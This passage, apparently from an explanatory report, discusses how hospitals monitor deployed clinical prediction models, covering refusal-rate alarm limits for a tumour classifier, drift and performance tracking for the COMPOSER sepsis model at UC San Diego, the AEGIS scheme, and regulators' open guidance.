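Hamburg tested about 31 tumours a month, and 17.6% scored below 0.84. The monthly alarm limit is 38%, so the refusal rate would have to more than double to trigger it. For a year's 370 tumours, the limit is 23.5%. A small laboratory can therefore quickly detect a sudden failure, such as a bad batch of chips, but a slow drift may take a year to show.

Sepsis models make so many predictions that the formula sets the limit too low. A 20-bed unit produces 3,360 patient-hours a week, so if the usual refusal rate is 25%, the limit is only 2.2 points higher. But hours from the same patient resemble one another, so a few unusual patients could push the rate over the limit. A limit based on how much the rate has varied from week to week would be better.

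Staff can't tell from an alarm alone what has changed. If half of Hamburg's samples became small biopsies like Frankfurt's, the share below 0.84 would rise to about 28%, even with nothing wrong in the laboratory. A fall in refusals can also be a bad sign. If a new records system filled in missing blood tests with normal values, COMPOSER might classify more cases as familiar and refuse fewer, although its inputs had become worse. Updating the model can also lower the refusal rate, so hospitals should start a new baseline with each version.

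The refusal rate also misses shifts that leave the model's confidence unchanged, such as concept shift in the strict sense, so hospitals need to check a random sample of accepted answers too.

At UC San Diego, a dashboard compared the median of every input with limits taken from the training data, and every two weeks the team measured COMPOSER's sensitivity and the share of its alerts that were correct. The team also had a written plan for when poor results would trigger retraining, but none had done so by the time of the 2024 paper. Even these direct measures need careful interpretation once doctors act on the alerts. If early antibiotics stop an infection from damaging a patient's organs, the patient never meets the definition of sepsis, and a useful alert counts as a false alarm.

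*AEGIS* (2026) proposes a more formal scheme for American and European rules. In its sepsis example, each new version of the model must pass a fixed test on the same 4,067 patients and is rejected if its sensitivity is below 0.65. A separate drift score, calculated from Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the data, triggers an alarm at 0.90. The fixed test can detect an update that makes the model worse, but because its patients stay the same, it can't show that the relation between measurements and sepsis has changed in new patients.

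Regulators have left most of these choices open. The US Food and Drug Administration and the European authorities stress that monitoring should continue after a model's release, but do not specify how to detect a decline in performance, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (January 2026). The paper adds that many health systems lack the equipment and expertise to monitor models routinely.
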